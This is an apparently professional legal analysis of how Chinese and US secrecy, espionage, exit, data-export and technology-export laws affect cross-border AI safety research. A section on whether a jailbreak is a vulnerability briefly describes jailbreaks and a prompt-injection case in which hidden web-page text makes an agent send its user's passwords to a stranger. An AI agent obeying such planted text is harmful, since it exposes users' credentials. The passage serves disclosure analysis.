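Article 64 introduces a lower category, work secrets. These are matters that a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains in its work and whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". The October 2023 draft covered only matters whose leak would harm the body's normal functions, national security or the public interest, but the final text dropped that list. The law leaves the details to separate measures.

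Lawyers disagree about how much this matters to outsiders. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School called the article on work secrets "the most problematic" in the law because individual departments might overuse the label, NBC Chicago reported. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly binds government bodies and that a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. In *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the revision to affect mainly agencies and companies with access to state secrets, but advises foreign companies that deal with them to take care.

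The text of the law better supports the second view. The duty to protect work secrets falls on the organisation that holds them, and the State Secrets Law sets no penalty for an outsider who hears one. Outsiders could still be at risk under the Counter-Espionage Law, because an internal government document that is only a work secret could be a "document related to national security or interests". For most foreigners, the more likely effect is that officials become more cautious. A researcher at a state institute who cannot tell whether a testing plan is a work secret has good reason not to share it.

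### How the definitions apply to safety work

Neither law mentions AI safety research, so what follows applies the general wording to common tasks.

**Interviewing laboratory staff about safeguards.** Suppose a foreign researcher asks engineers at a Chinese company how they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. If they describe methods that the company has published or agreed to discuss, nobody is stealing or illegally providing anything. The company's unpublished methods are ordinarily trade secrets, which other laws protect. But if she asks how the company protects its weights from theft, or what it has built for the police or the army, an engineer who answers without permission may be illegally providing information that relates to national security. If she pays for the interview, she may be illegally buying that information.

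**Collecting incident reports.** Under the text of the law, it is safe to compile a list of failures that newspapers or companies have publicly reported. Reports that companies have filed privately with a regulator could be work secrets or even state secrets. The hardest case is a large private database of failures in hospitals, power networks and government offices. Each entry may be harmless, but together the entries could show where the country is vulnerable, which is the problem Article 36 addresses.

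A general conversation about China's shortage of compute has little to do with secrets, but asking for exact figures is riskier. The US government would like to know how many advanced chips a laboratory has, where it got them and which domestic factories will supply the next ones, to help enforce its chip controls. A Chinese official could therefore plausibly say that these facts bear on national interests. Safety researchers ask for such figures to estimate how capable the next model will be, but Article 4 makes no exception for good purposes.

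**Testing for dangerous biological or cyber abilities.** Testing an unreleased model inside a Beijing laboratory depends more on permission than testing open weights in London, which uses only what the developer has already published. If the developer has authorised the work and agreed in writing which results may leave, it is hard to describe the testers as stealing or spying out information. But the authorities are likely to treat a result showing that the model can break into software used by Chinese ministries as sensitive, even if the tester discovered it herself. Rules on data exports would also apply. The provision on network attacks covers only people acting with or for an espionage organisation, but an experiment that reached a real Chinese network could break ordinary laws against hacking.

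Lawyers and foreign governments fear that the laws will be applied much more broadly. NCSC (2023), the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned that Chinese officials could consider any document or data relevant to national security, and it named academics and researchers among those at risk. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the risk of violations is growing for foreign businesses that hold sensitive data. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) similarly argues that the secrecy law's ambiguity leaves the state free to decide how to enforce it. These sources are right that the wording gives researchers no boundary they can rely on, although NCSC is not a neutral observer and law firms sell advice on these risks.

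### Enforcement since 2023

The best-known actions began before the revised law took effect. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and other clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The publicly reported penalty was a fine of about $1.5 million from Beijing's statistics bureau for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval, not for espionage. Mintz announced in March 2025 that all five were free.

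In May 2023 state television showed officers searching offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connects paying clients with industry experts. It accused the firm of letting foreign clients obtain sensitive information through paid interviews. Of the early cases, this is the closest in method to safety research, because researchers also interview experts to learn what laboratories do in practice. But Capvision's clients paid by the hour and often wanted facts about defence and advanced industry, which limits the resemblance.

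The authorities also detained a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas in March 2023. He had reportedly worked in China for two decades and was about to go home (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). They formally arrested him in October, and on 16 July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage (AFP, *China jails Japanese national for espionage*, 2025). He did not appeal (Pharma Japan, *Astellas Employee Did Not Appeal, Prison Sentence Finalized in China*, 2025). *Lack of transparency in sentencing of Japanese 'spy'* (Kudo and Yoshinaga, 2025) describes concern about how little the Chinese authorities disclose in such cases. Other foreigners cannot learn from his case what to avoid without knowing what he did.

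In November 2024 a Beijing court sentenced Dong Yuyu, a veteran Chinese journalist, to seven years in prison for espionage. His family said the court had classified Japanese diplomats he met as agents of an espionage organisation, according to JURIST's *China court sentences journalist to seven years imprisonment for espionage* (2024). The family's statement is the only account of the court's reasoning. Once a court regards a foreigner as such an agent, prosecutors can use the provisions on espionage organisations, some of which do not require any secret to have been passed on. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are government bodies, so a Chinese expert who regularly briefs their staff might worry about how officials would see those meetings, although no reported case has treated an AI institute in this way.

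A case from the semiconductor industry is closer to AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed in October 2024 that the authorities had arrested a South Korean citizen on suspicion of espionage. South Korean media identified him as an engineer who had worked for the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT, and said officers had detained him in December 2023, after the revised law took effect.

None of these cases involved an AI safety researcher. The authorities may still have investigated one, because China does not publish a full record of espionage cases and families often stay silent. More encouragingly, public exchanges on AI safety have continued, including the forum Yoshua Bengio attended in Shanghai in July 2026.

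The Chinese government says that foreigners who obey the law have nothing to fear and that ordinary business and academic exchange remains welcome. Reuters reported in *China hands 3-1/2-year prison sentence to Astellas’ Japanese employee, Nikkei says* (2025) that a foreign ministry spokesperson, commenting on the Astellas case, said the judicial authorities handle cases according to law. The Counter-Espionage Law forbids officers to exceed their powers or infringe lawful rights. These assurances probably describe how officials treat most visitors, but they would be more useful to researchers if the government also explained which activities it does not consider ordinary exchange.

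### Permission for Chinese researchers to travel

Chinese researchers also face limits on travelling abroad to meet foreigners. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching of staff. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* describes that advice and a stricter rule reported in May 2026. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that staff on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad.

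The Chinese government has published no rule that matches this account. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, writes that the policy reportedly covers founders, researchers and executives, but that it is unclear whether the need for approval depends on seniority or the kind of work. He adds that China has long held the passports of some academics and managers of state-owned companies. Extending this practice to private AI firms would be new.

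Bloomberg's report is plausible because older law already allows much of this. Under Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, anyone in a post with access to state secrets needs approval to leave China, and officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause great loss to national interests. Article 46 continues the restrictions for a period after the person leaves the post. A professor who also works on a military project could therefore need approval to attend an unrelated safety workshop in Singapore. A private-company engineer who does no secret work would not need approval under these articles, so if Bloomberg is right that such people need it, the requirement must rest on some other power or on informal pressure.

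One possible legal basis for the travel limits is Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, which lets the Ministry of State Security stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if he might harm national security or cause significant loss to national interests once abroad. The citizen need not have done anything wrong. But the article covers decisions about individuals and does not create a general permit system.

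Nusca reports that China barred the co-founders of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, from leaving the country. Nusca also reports that in April 2026 officials demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the company.

### The exit and entry rules of 2026

A new regulation links travel to China's technology export controls. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July 2026 and it took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text beside an edited machine translation.

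Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the regulation does not create a general approval system for leaving China. Restricting someone's travel requires a violation, and the person's job or employer is not enough. But they list AI research staff among those who need particular care, and they warn that a conversation, remote access or a laptop could transfer controlled technology. Depending on what the export catalogue covers, an engineer in Beijing who explains an unpublished training method to foreign colleagues over a video call might break the export rules and then be barred from leaving China.

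The words "may endanger" allow officials to act before harm is done, according to a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), who also points out that a ban on leaving is not an arrest. But Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, observes that this kind of ban has no fixed time limit, unlike the others in the same legal article.

| Power | Whom it can stop from leaving | Grounds | Duration |
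|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, Articles 45 and 46 | People in posts with access to state secrets, and for a time after they leave those posts | No approval for the trip | As long as the person is in the post, then a further period under secrecy rules |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | Chinese citizens | Possible serious harm to the country once abroad | A period that the ministry sets |
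| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | Anyone, including foreigners | Suspicion of espionage | Until the grounds disappear |
| 2026 regulation, Article 4 | Chinese citizens | A breach of technology export rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | No fixed limit |
| 2026 regulation, Article 4 | Chinese citizens | Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | Six months to three years from their return |

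Under the 2026 regulation, officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people will learn of the ban only at the airport. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's guide to the regulation, found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology provision as of 6 November 2026. This is weak evidence, and such a search would miss any ban that officials kept secret.

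Articles 3 and 5 deal with foreigners' entry into China. Someone who gives false information in a visa application can be barred from entering for one to five years, and a Chinese host is responsible for the truth of its invitation letter. If a university invites a visitor for a conference and she then spends three weeks testing its models, both could have to explain why the visit didn't match its stated purpose.

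Two supply-chain decrees that the State Council issued in April 2026 also create a risk for staff of foreign companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, the decrees allow exit bans on employees of companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China. A company that refuses to work with a Chinese laboratory because of a US restriction might be accused of helping to enforce sanctions, but only if the decrees' protections cover that laboratory.

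For Chinese participants, the practical effect depends mostly on where they work. Concordia AI's delegation was able to visit San Francisco in October 2026, after the new regulation took effect, but Concordia AI does not train frontier models. An engineer at DeepSeek may find the same trip much harder. A foreign think tank can avoid the Overseas NGO Law by holding a workshop in Singapore, but the engineers it most wants to hear from may then be unable to attend. Organisers who want them there should ask early whether each guest needs approval and agree beforehand which technical details the guest may discuss.

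## Moving research data between China and the United States

China and the United States each restrict the export of data about their own residents and put few limits on data coming in. A joint study therefore has to satisfy Chinese law for its Chinese records and US law for its American ones. The Chinese restrictions depend on what the data contain and how many people they describe. The US restrictions also depend on whether money or another benefit changes hands. Anonymizing the records can free them from the Chinese restrictions entirely, but it does not affect whether the US rule applies.

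### How Chinese law sorts data

Three laws govern data leaving China: the Cybersecurity Law (2016), the Data Security Law (2021), and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). Together they sort data into four groups.

- **Important data** are defined by the harm that a leak or misuse could do to the country or the public. Ministries and regions work out what this covers in their own fields.
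- **Personal information** is any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person. Truly anonymous data fall outside it.
- **Sensitive personal information** is personal information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include health, biometric and financial data, religious beliefs, records of a person's movements, and anything about a child under 14.
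- **Other data**, such as benchmark scores or test questions that researchers wrote themselves, need no data-export procedure, though China's controls on technology exports may cover model weights and code.

Important data are the hardest for safety researchers to recognise because the definition depends on what might happen after a leak. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's current export rules, the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), requires a laboratory to identify and declare its important data. However, the laboratory needs the clearance required for important data only if a department or region has notified it that the data are important or has publicly listed them as such. A State Council regulation in force since January 2025, which ranks above the Provisions, repeats these rules. The Counter-Espionage Law gives the laboratory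 no such protection.

### The three routes out of China

Personal information and important data can leave China through a security assessment, a standard contract or certification. The volumes below are numbers of people, counted from 1 January each year.

| What the exporter sends abroad in a year | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
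| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and major banks, generally need an assessment for any personal information they export.

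A **security assessment** is a review by the national internet regulator, and the exporter applies for it through the provincial regulator. Under the 2022 assessment measures, the exporter must first do its own risk assessment, covering why the foreign recipient needs the data, how much is leaving, how sensitive it is, and whether the recipient can protect it. The review nominally takes 45 working days once the regulator accepts the file, and longer in complex cases. A favourable result lasts three years.

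A **standard contract** is a fixed text that the exporter signs with the foreign recipient and files with the provincial regulator within ten working days after it takes effect. An exporter may not split a large transfer into smaller ones to qualify for this route. For **certification**, an accredited body examines how the exporter handles personal information and issues a certificate valid for three years. Detailed measures for certification took effect on 1 January 2026. For a single study, the contract will usually be simpler than certification.

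The 2024 Provisions prevail wherever they conflict with the earlier measures, but older guides may still quote the stricter 2022 thresholds. Under those, an exporter needed an assessment once it had sent abroad ordinary information on a total of 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, increased some fines and added an article on AI, but it did not replace the 2024 thresholds.

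Volumes are counted across the whole exporting institution, not for each project. If a university has already sent abroad ordinary information on 90,000 people since January, a professor's study of 20,000 more takes it over the threshold. The regulator also treats remote access as an export, so if a researcher in California can view records on a Beijing server, those records count as exported.

Even when a transfer is small enough to need none of the three procedures, Article 10 requires the exporter to meet the legal requirements on notice, consent and impact assessment. In an ordinary study, researchers must tell participants who will receive their data abroad and why, and must get consent for the transfer separately from consent for the study. A company with only thousands of old chat logs may therefore be unable to share them with a foreign laboratory if its users agreed only to general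 terms of service. Serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

A pilot free trade zone may publish a "negative list" of data that need clearance, and exporters in the zone can send data not on the list abroad without any of the three procedures. A research body registered in Lin-gang, for example, should check the zone's list before starting any of them. The exemption does not cover a partner elsewhere in China.

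### What the academic exemption adds

Under Article 3 of the Provisions, data that researchers collect or produce in academic cooperation may leave China without any of the three procedures if they contain neither personal information nor important data.

The 2024 exemption is narrower than it sounds. The 2022 measures applied only to important data and personal information, so a file with neither already needed no assessment. The exemption's main value is probably that a professor can reassure a cautious legal office by showing it a provision that mentions her kind of work. It covers a spreadsheet of model scores or a list of common failures, but not the conversations of identifiable users, even if a university collected them.

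Article 4 is more useful for foreign data. If a Californian university sends records of American users to a partner in Beijing for processing, the partner can return them without an assessment, contract or certificate. The exemption lapses if anyone adds Chinese personal information or important data during the processing, so the partners should keep the American records separate.

Under the State Council's 2018 measures on scientific data, publicly funded Chinese researchers have a further duty when a foreign journal asks for the data behind a paper: they must first give the data to their own institution. The measures cover raw and derived data from research in science and engineering, according to the definition quoted by the Chinese science ministry's evaluation centre. This filing duty does not create another route for exporting data, but it can delay the release of a dataset that foreign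 co-authors had promised to publish with the paper.

### Requests from foreign courts and police

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the country to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban. Neither ban depends on how sensitive the data are, so the academic exemption offers no protection. An organisation that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious, and the staff responsible can also be fined.

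Suppose a family sues an American chatbot company, and the court demands the records of a safety study run jointly by universities in California and Beijing. The Californian university can hand over its own files. The Beijing university needs Chinese government approval to send the court files stored on its server. A copy that had already lawfully reached California is no longer only "stored in China", and a US court would expect the Californian university to produce it. If the copy left China under a standard contract, the Californian university must immediately tell its Chinese partner about the request.

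Handing test results to a government AI institute is different, because such an institute is usually neither a court nor a law enforcement body. But the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which enforces export controls. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably want a written promise that the testers won't share its results, though a legal demand may override that promise.

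### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

China also restricts what researchers may tell foreigners about security flaws in products. In July 2021, three agencies, including the industry ministry, issued rules on vulnerabilities in network hardware and software, which took effect that September. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Under Article 9, people who find vulnerabilities may not give undisclosed details to any organisation or individual abroad, except the product's provider.

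A researcher in Beijing who finds that an OpenAI application exposes other users' conversations may therefore tell OpenAI, but not Britain's AI Security Institute. Telling only the provider may not satisfy the Chinese authorities. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to Chinese press reports at the time. The company had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation behind it, but had not promptly told the ministry.

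It would be unwise to assume that Article 9 does not cover a private email. The ban uses the word "provide", and private sharing is the most obvious way to pass on undisclosed details. A lawyer could still argue that private emails fall outside the article because it begins by addressing people who publish vulnerabilities.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The rules predate public chatbots and do not mention model behaviour. An attacker who exploits an ordinary software vulnerability uses an error to read files, run code or disable a system. A user who gets a chatbot to write a dangerous recipe has done none of these things, and the software has run as designed. But the user has defeated a safeguard, and a regulator could call that a security flaw.

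The stronger reading is that the rules cover a jailbreak if it gives an attacker control over something other than the model's text, but not if it only produces forbidden text. If hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger, the result is the same as with a conventional vulnerability. Many jailbreaks will fall between these two cases, and agents are making such jailbreaks more common.

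A Chinese tester can reduce the risk by reporting the working prompts to the developer first and giving foreign colleagues only success rates and general descriptions until the developer has fixed and disclosed the problem. Foreigners who find a jailbreak by running open weights in London face much less risk, since the rules target activity in China, but their co-author in Beijing is still at risk if he sends them his own findings.

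### The US rule on bulk personal data

The US Justice Department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its auditing and due-diligence duties followed that October. The department's *Data Security* page describes the programme as "effectively export controls" on Americans' sensitive data. The rule applies to US persons. It usually restricts a transfer to China only if the data are sensitive and in bulk, a "covered person" gets access to them, and the access comes through a commercial arrangement.

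The bulk thresholds are in the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), the text of the rule:

| Kind of data | Bulk means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Other large-scale molecular data about humans, such as data on proteins | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voice prints | 1,000 US persons |
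| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 US devices |
| Health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with an IP address | 100,000 US persons |

The thresholds apply to the total data in all covered transactions between the same two parties over any 12-month period. Two deliveries of health data, each on a different 6,000 people, therefore count as a bulk transfer of data on 12,000 people. If a file combines several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The thresholds apply even if the sender has encrypted the data or removed the names. Location data from certain sensitive government sites count in any quantity, as do data that a party markets as being about government employees.

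Universities in China are covered persons, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's staff guidance, *Data Security Program*. Their foreign employees outside the United States are also covered persons, as are foreigners who live mainly in China. Chinese citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese doctoral student in California is a US person under the rule and has the same duties as her American colleagues.

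Most of the freedom academics have under the rule comes from its condition that a transaction be commercial. The rule covers four arrangements: data brokerage (selling data, licensing access to them or a similar deal), vendor agreements, employment and investment. Brokerage with a covered person is prohibited. The other three are lawful if the US party meets federal security requirements that keep covered persons from seeing the data. However, any deal that gives covered persons bulk genomic or similar biological data is prohibited.

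The rule can treat the same university research differently depending on whether data is shared in return for a financial benefit, as two of its examples show. In the first, an American researcher shares bulk biological data with a colleague in China so that they can write a paper, and neither side pays the other. The rule does not restrict this. In the second, a Chinese university gives an American researcher a grant that requires her to share bulk health and biological data on Americans. This is prohibited brokerage, because the university gets the data in return for the grant.

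The colleagues in the unpaid example send each other data, so swapping files for a joint paper does not seem to count as payment. Free computing power or access to an unreleased model might count, because the rule also refers to "other valuable consideration". Safety researchers often receive such help from the companies they study, so they should look at the whole arrangement before calling it unpaid.

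In *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the notice that accompanied the final rule, the Department of Justice refused several commenters' requests for a general exemption for research without federal funding. It argued that the commercial condition already excluded much research, and that private projects lacked the protections that federal agencies can write into grants. Work under a federal grant is exempt only as far as the grant covers it, so a grant that pays for computers would not exempt a separate contract giving a Chinese laboratory the data. The rule also does not cover data already in an unrestricted public repository or an American's access to Chinese data. For anything else, a university can apply for a licence.

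The rule also covers some indirect transfers. An American university that sells or licenses bulk data to a European partner must include a contract term that forbids the partner to pass the data on to China through a similar deal. The university also cannot fly a Beijing colleague to California to collect a file that it could not lawfully send him. In one of the rule's examples, a company may not license a chatbot to Chinese users if it knows, or should know, that they can extract bulk health data from the chatbot's training material. A safety team that trains a model on American users' conversations and licenses it to a Chinese partner could have the same problem.

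These provisions seem to have changed little since 2025. On 1 May 2026 the Department of Justice's page listed an April 2025 correction as the only amendment, and in mid-July the official online text of the department's rule contained the same list of definitions. Civil penalties can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026).

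These three lawyers call enforcement "active", but the cases they describe are private lawsuits about online advertising and tracking, and they mention no penalty against a university. The lawsuits matter to anyone who records chatbot conversations. The plaintiffs argue that passing communications to Chinese-linked firms in breach of the rule also breaks a wiretapping statute, even if one party consented to the recording. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one such case proceed, but that does not mean the plaintiffs will win.

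### A joint study of 40,000 chatbot users

Suppose a university in Beijing and one in California study how 20,000 Chinese and 20,000 American adults respond to a chatbot. Each university recruits participants in its own country. The participants rate the chatbot's answers, and some also fill in a questionnaire about depression so the researchers can study whether the chatbot harms vulnerable people. The study collects no voice prints, financial data or precise locations. Neither university has sent similar data to the other, and neither handles data that the authorities have listed as important.

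| File, with about the same number of users from each country | Beijing to California | California to Beijing, unpaid joint paper | California to Beijing, Chinese grant that requires sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and account codes of 20,000 users | No special procedure if the Beijing university stays under 100,000 people that year; notice, consent and impact assessment still apply | Allowed | Allowed, because the file is below the bulk threshold |
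| Ratings and depression answers of 20,000 users | Security assessment | Allowed | Prohibited without a licence |
| Separate file of depression answers from 6,000 users | Standard contract or certification | Allowed | Allowed if the year's total stays at or below 10,000 people |
| Truly anonymous depression answers of 20,000 users | No special procedure | Allowed | Prohibited without a licence |
| Average results for large groups | No special procedure | Allowed | Allowed |

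The 6,000 users' answers need a separate file because of the US rule on combined data. If the Californians left those answers in a table with the identifiers of all 20,000 participants, the government could apply the health threshold of 10,000 to the whole table, which would exceed it.

The conversations are harder to classify than the ratings. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and children without being asked, so a transcript file may contain sensitive information on an unknown number of users. Each university would have to screen its transcripts to determine which row of the table applied. If it could not screen them reliably, it would be safer to treat the file as sensitive.

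Anonymising the data helps only the Chinese university. Replacing names with codes does not satisfy Chinese law if someone can still reverse the process, for example with a key that the Beijing team keeps. The team would have to destroy the key and remove any details that identify a person. This is feasible for a table of ratings but difficult for long conversations, in which someone may describe her job, town and family. Under US rules, an anonymous file of health answers from 20,000 Americans is still bulk data, so the Chinese grant remains a problem.

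**Analysing in place** can avoid both sets of rules. Each university keeps its own users' records, runs the same analysis and sends the other only the results. The partners must not give each other a remote login, because both governments treat that as access to the data. Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* guidance advises its researchers to seek a review before giving foreign collaborators such access. An American researcher could instead travel to Beijing, work on the Chinese university's computer and bring home only summary tables.

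**Exchanging only results** works in both directions if the groups are large enough to hide individuals. A table showing that 31 percent of Chinese users and 27 percent of American users trusted the chatbot's medical advice (invented figures) contains no one's personal data, though a row about the only three users in a small town might. Averages also leave out the few conversations in which the chatbot encouraged someone to harm himself, which a safety researcher may care about most. The teams could agree on common definitions, have local staff read those conversations, and then exchange counts and invented examples that show the same failure. But neither team could check the other's reading of the originals.

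For most studies of this size, the easiest plan is to send the Chinese ratings to California under the exemption for small transfers and combine them there with the American ratings. The depression answers can stay in the country where they were collected. If the California team later wants to publish the combined ratings, the Chinese participants' consent must cover that too, because publication gives their data to many more recipients than one university.

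## China's export controls on AI technology

China's data rules would let a model's weights or a new training method leave the country if they contain no personal information or important data, but China controls them as technology through the export catalogue. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes to add the core technology of the country's largest and best AI models to the catalogue. The additions were apparently still a draft in early December. However, the announcement immediately required anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list to register the export with the Commerce Ministry first.

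### How the catalogue works

Chinese law sorts technology into three groups for export. Nobody may export prohibited technology, and exporters need a licence for restricted technology. They can export all other technology freely but must register the contract. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), translated into English by Georgetown University's CSET, lists the first two groups. Its restricted section is much longer than its prohibited section.

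The catalogue dates from 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and accepted open trade as the general rule. It listed the exceptions, which were at first ordinary civilian technologies, according to the Japanese export control centre CISTEC in *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023). A revision in 2020 added many advanced technologies with a bearing on security. These included algorithms, which were added just after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

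The list has also shrunk at times. In December 2023 the ministries cut it from 164 entries to 134 and eased some of the entries on AI and internet technology, according to the law firm Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024). In July 2025 they added battery technologies. Technology with military uses falls under a separate set of dual-use controls. For example, UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) reports that those controls will cover certain robots and the software for training them from 29 December 2026.

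Provincial commerce departments issue the licences for restricted technology after reviewing each application with their science and technology counterparts. The exporter must first apply for a letter of intent, which it needs before substantive negotiations or signing a contract, according to National Law Review (2026). It then submits the signed contract and applies for the licence. The regulations give officials 30 working days for the first step and 15 for the second. Researchers usually reverse this order, settling the details of a project before seeking legal advice.

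Under the regulations, exporting technology means moving it out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, which covers much more than sales. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026) lists patent licences, transfers of secret know-how and technical services among the forms an export can take. A Beijing laboratory exports technology if it lets a London institute run its model in London, because the institute can then use the technology even though the laboratory still owns the model. Teaching foreigners an unpublished method may count as a technical service. A joint project can also involve an export if the Chinese side contributes listed technology and the foreign side takes it out of China.

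### What is a draft and what is already in force

The proposal covers 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The ministries would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17. The non-AI entries concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November on the technologies, the thresholds and the planned exemptions.

No final catalogue seems to have appeared since. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis dated 20 November, describes the scope as unsettled, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, still calls the list a draft. A laboratory therefore does not yet need a licence under the new entries, but it must still check the existing catalogue.

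The registration duty lasts from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when an exporter:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- brings technology in China under a foreign owner or controller;
- does anything else that the Commerce Ministry later specifies.

The controls also cover exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

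National Law Review stresses that registration requires only a filing, not approval. As the draft is written, exporters can still send a registered technology out of China, even one that the draft would ban, unless another law prohibits it. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision with such a requirement and suggests that Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license.

The first reported registrations were by the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, announced that both had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, relays the announcement. The announcement came six days after the registration duty began, so the procedure can evidently be quick. But the account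 had reason to pick encouraging examples, and gave no details of what the companies filed. The two cases suggest that companies are registering open-source releases even though the published triggers do not mention them. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which would fit a public release.

### Which models the draft would restrict

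The main entry restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests.

**Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in the training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October 2026, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

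One test is whether a model has **at least 2 trillion parameters**, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above this threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. This test will probably matter most in the next year or two. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, and many build models that have very many parameters but use only a fraction of them for any one answer. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A company close to the threshold could design its next model to stay just below it.

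The model qualifies if it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export in public evaluations by leading testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, training efficiency, safety or other measures. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ.

Because the third test mentions safety, a foreign group that publishes a respected safety leaderboard could bring a small Chinese model under the licensing rule by ranking it in the top ten. The developer would then need permission to give the same group the weights of the model's unreleased successor if, by the time of export, the successor had also reached the top ten or met another test.

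A separate entry restricts large models of any size that developers train on important data and then provide as services. It exempts data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. It also exempts models for which important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, provided that the data do not substantially improve core research abilities in the field concerned, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model's answers do not reproduce the data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model outside this entry can still meet one of the other three tests. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class that bears directly on national security and the foundations of the economy, would fall under a ban. A foreign partner can look up a model's size and rank but usually has to rely on what the developer says about its training data.

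### Access, publication and open-source releases

For models that meet one of the three tests, the draft covers weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient. In answers published with the announcement, the Commerce Ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. Someone abroad can therefore use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without triggering the controls, because they receive only the model's answers. A lightweight version that runs on a user's own device is also outside the controls, although the ministry did not define "lightweight".

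The ministry applied the exclusion for API access to restricted models but not to models trained on core data. The draft says developers provide models trained on core data as services, so a foreign tester might not be allowed to use these models over the internet.

Technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper is also exempt from the AI entries, so anyone can still download and test Kimi K3, despite its size. However, most Chinese developers who publish weights keep their training code and data preparation private, so a request for the code would need separate analysis.

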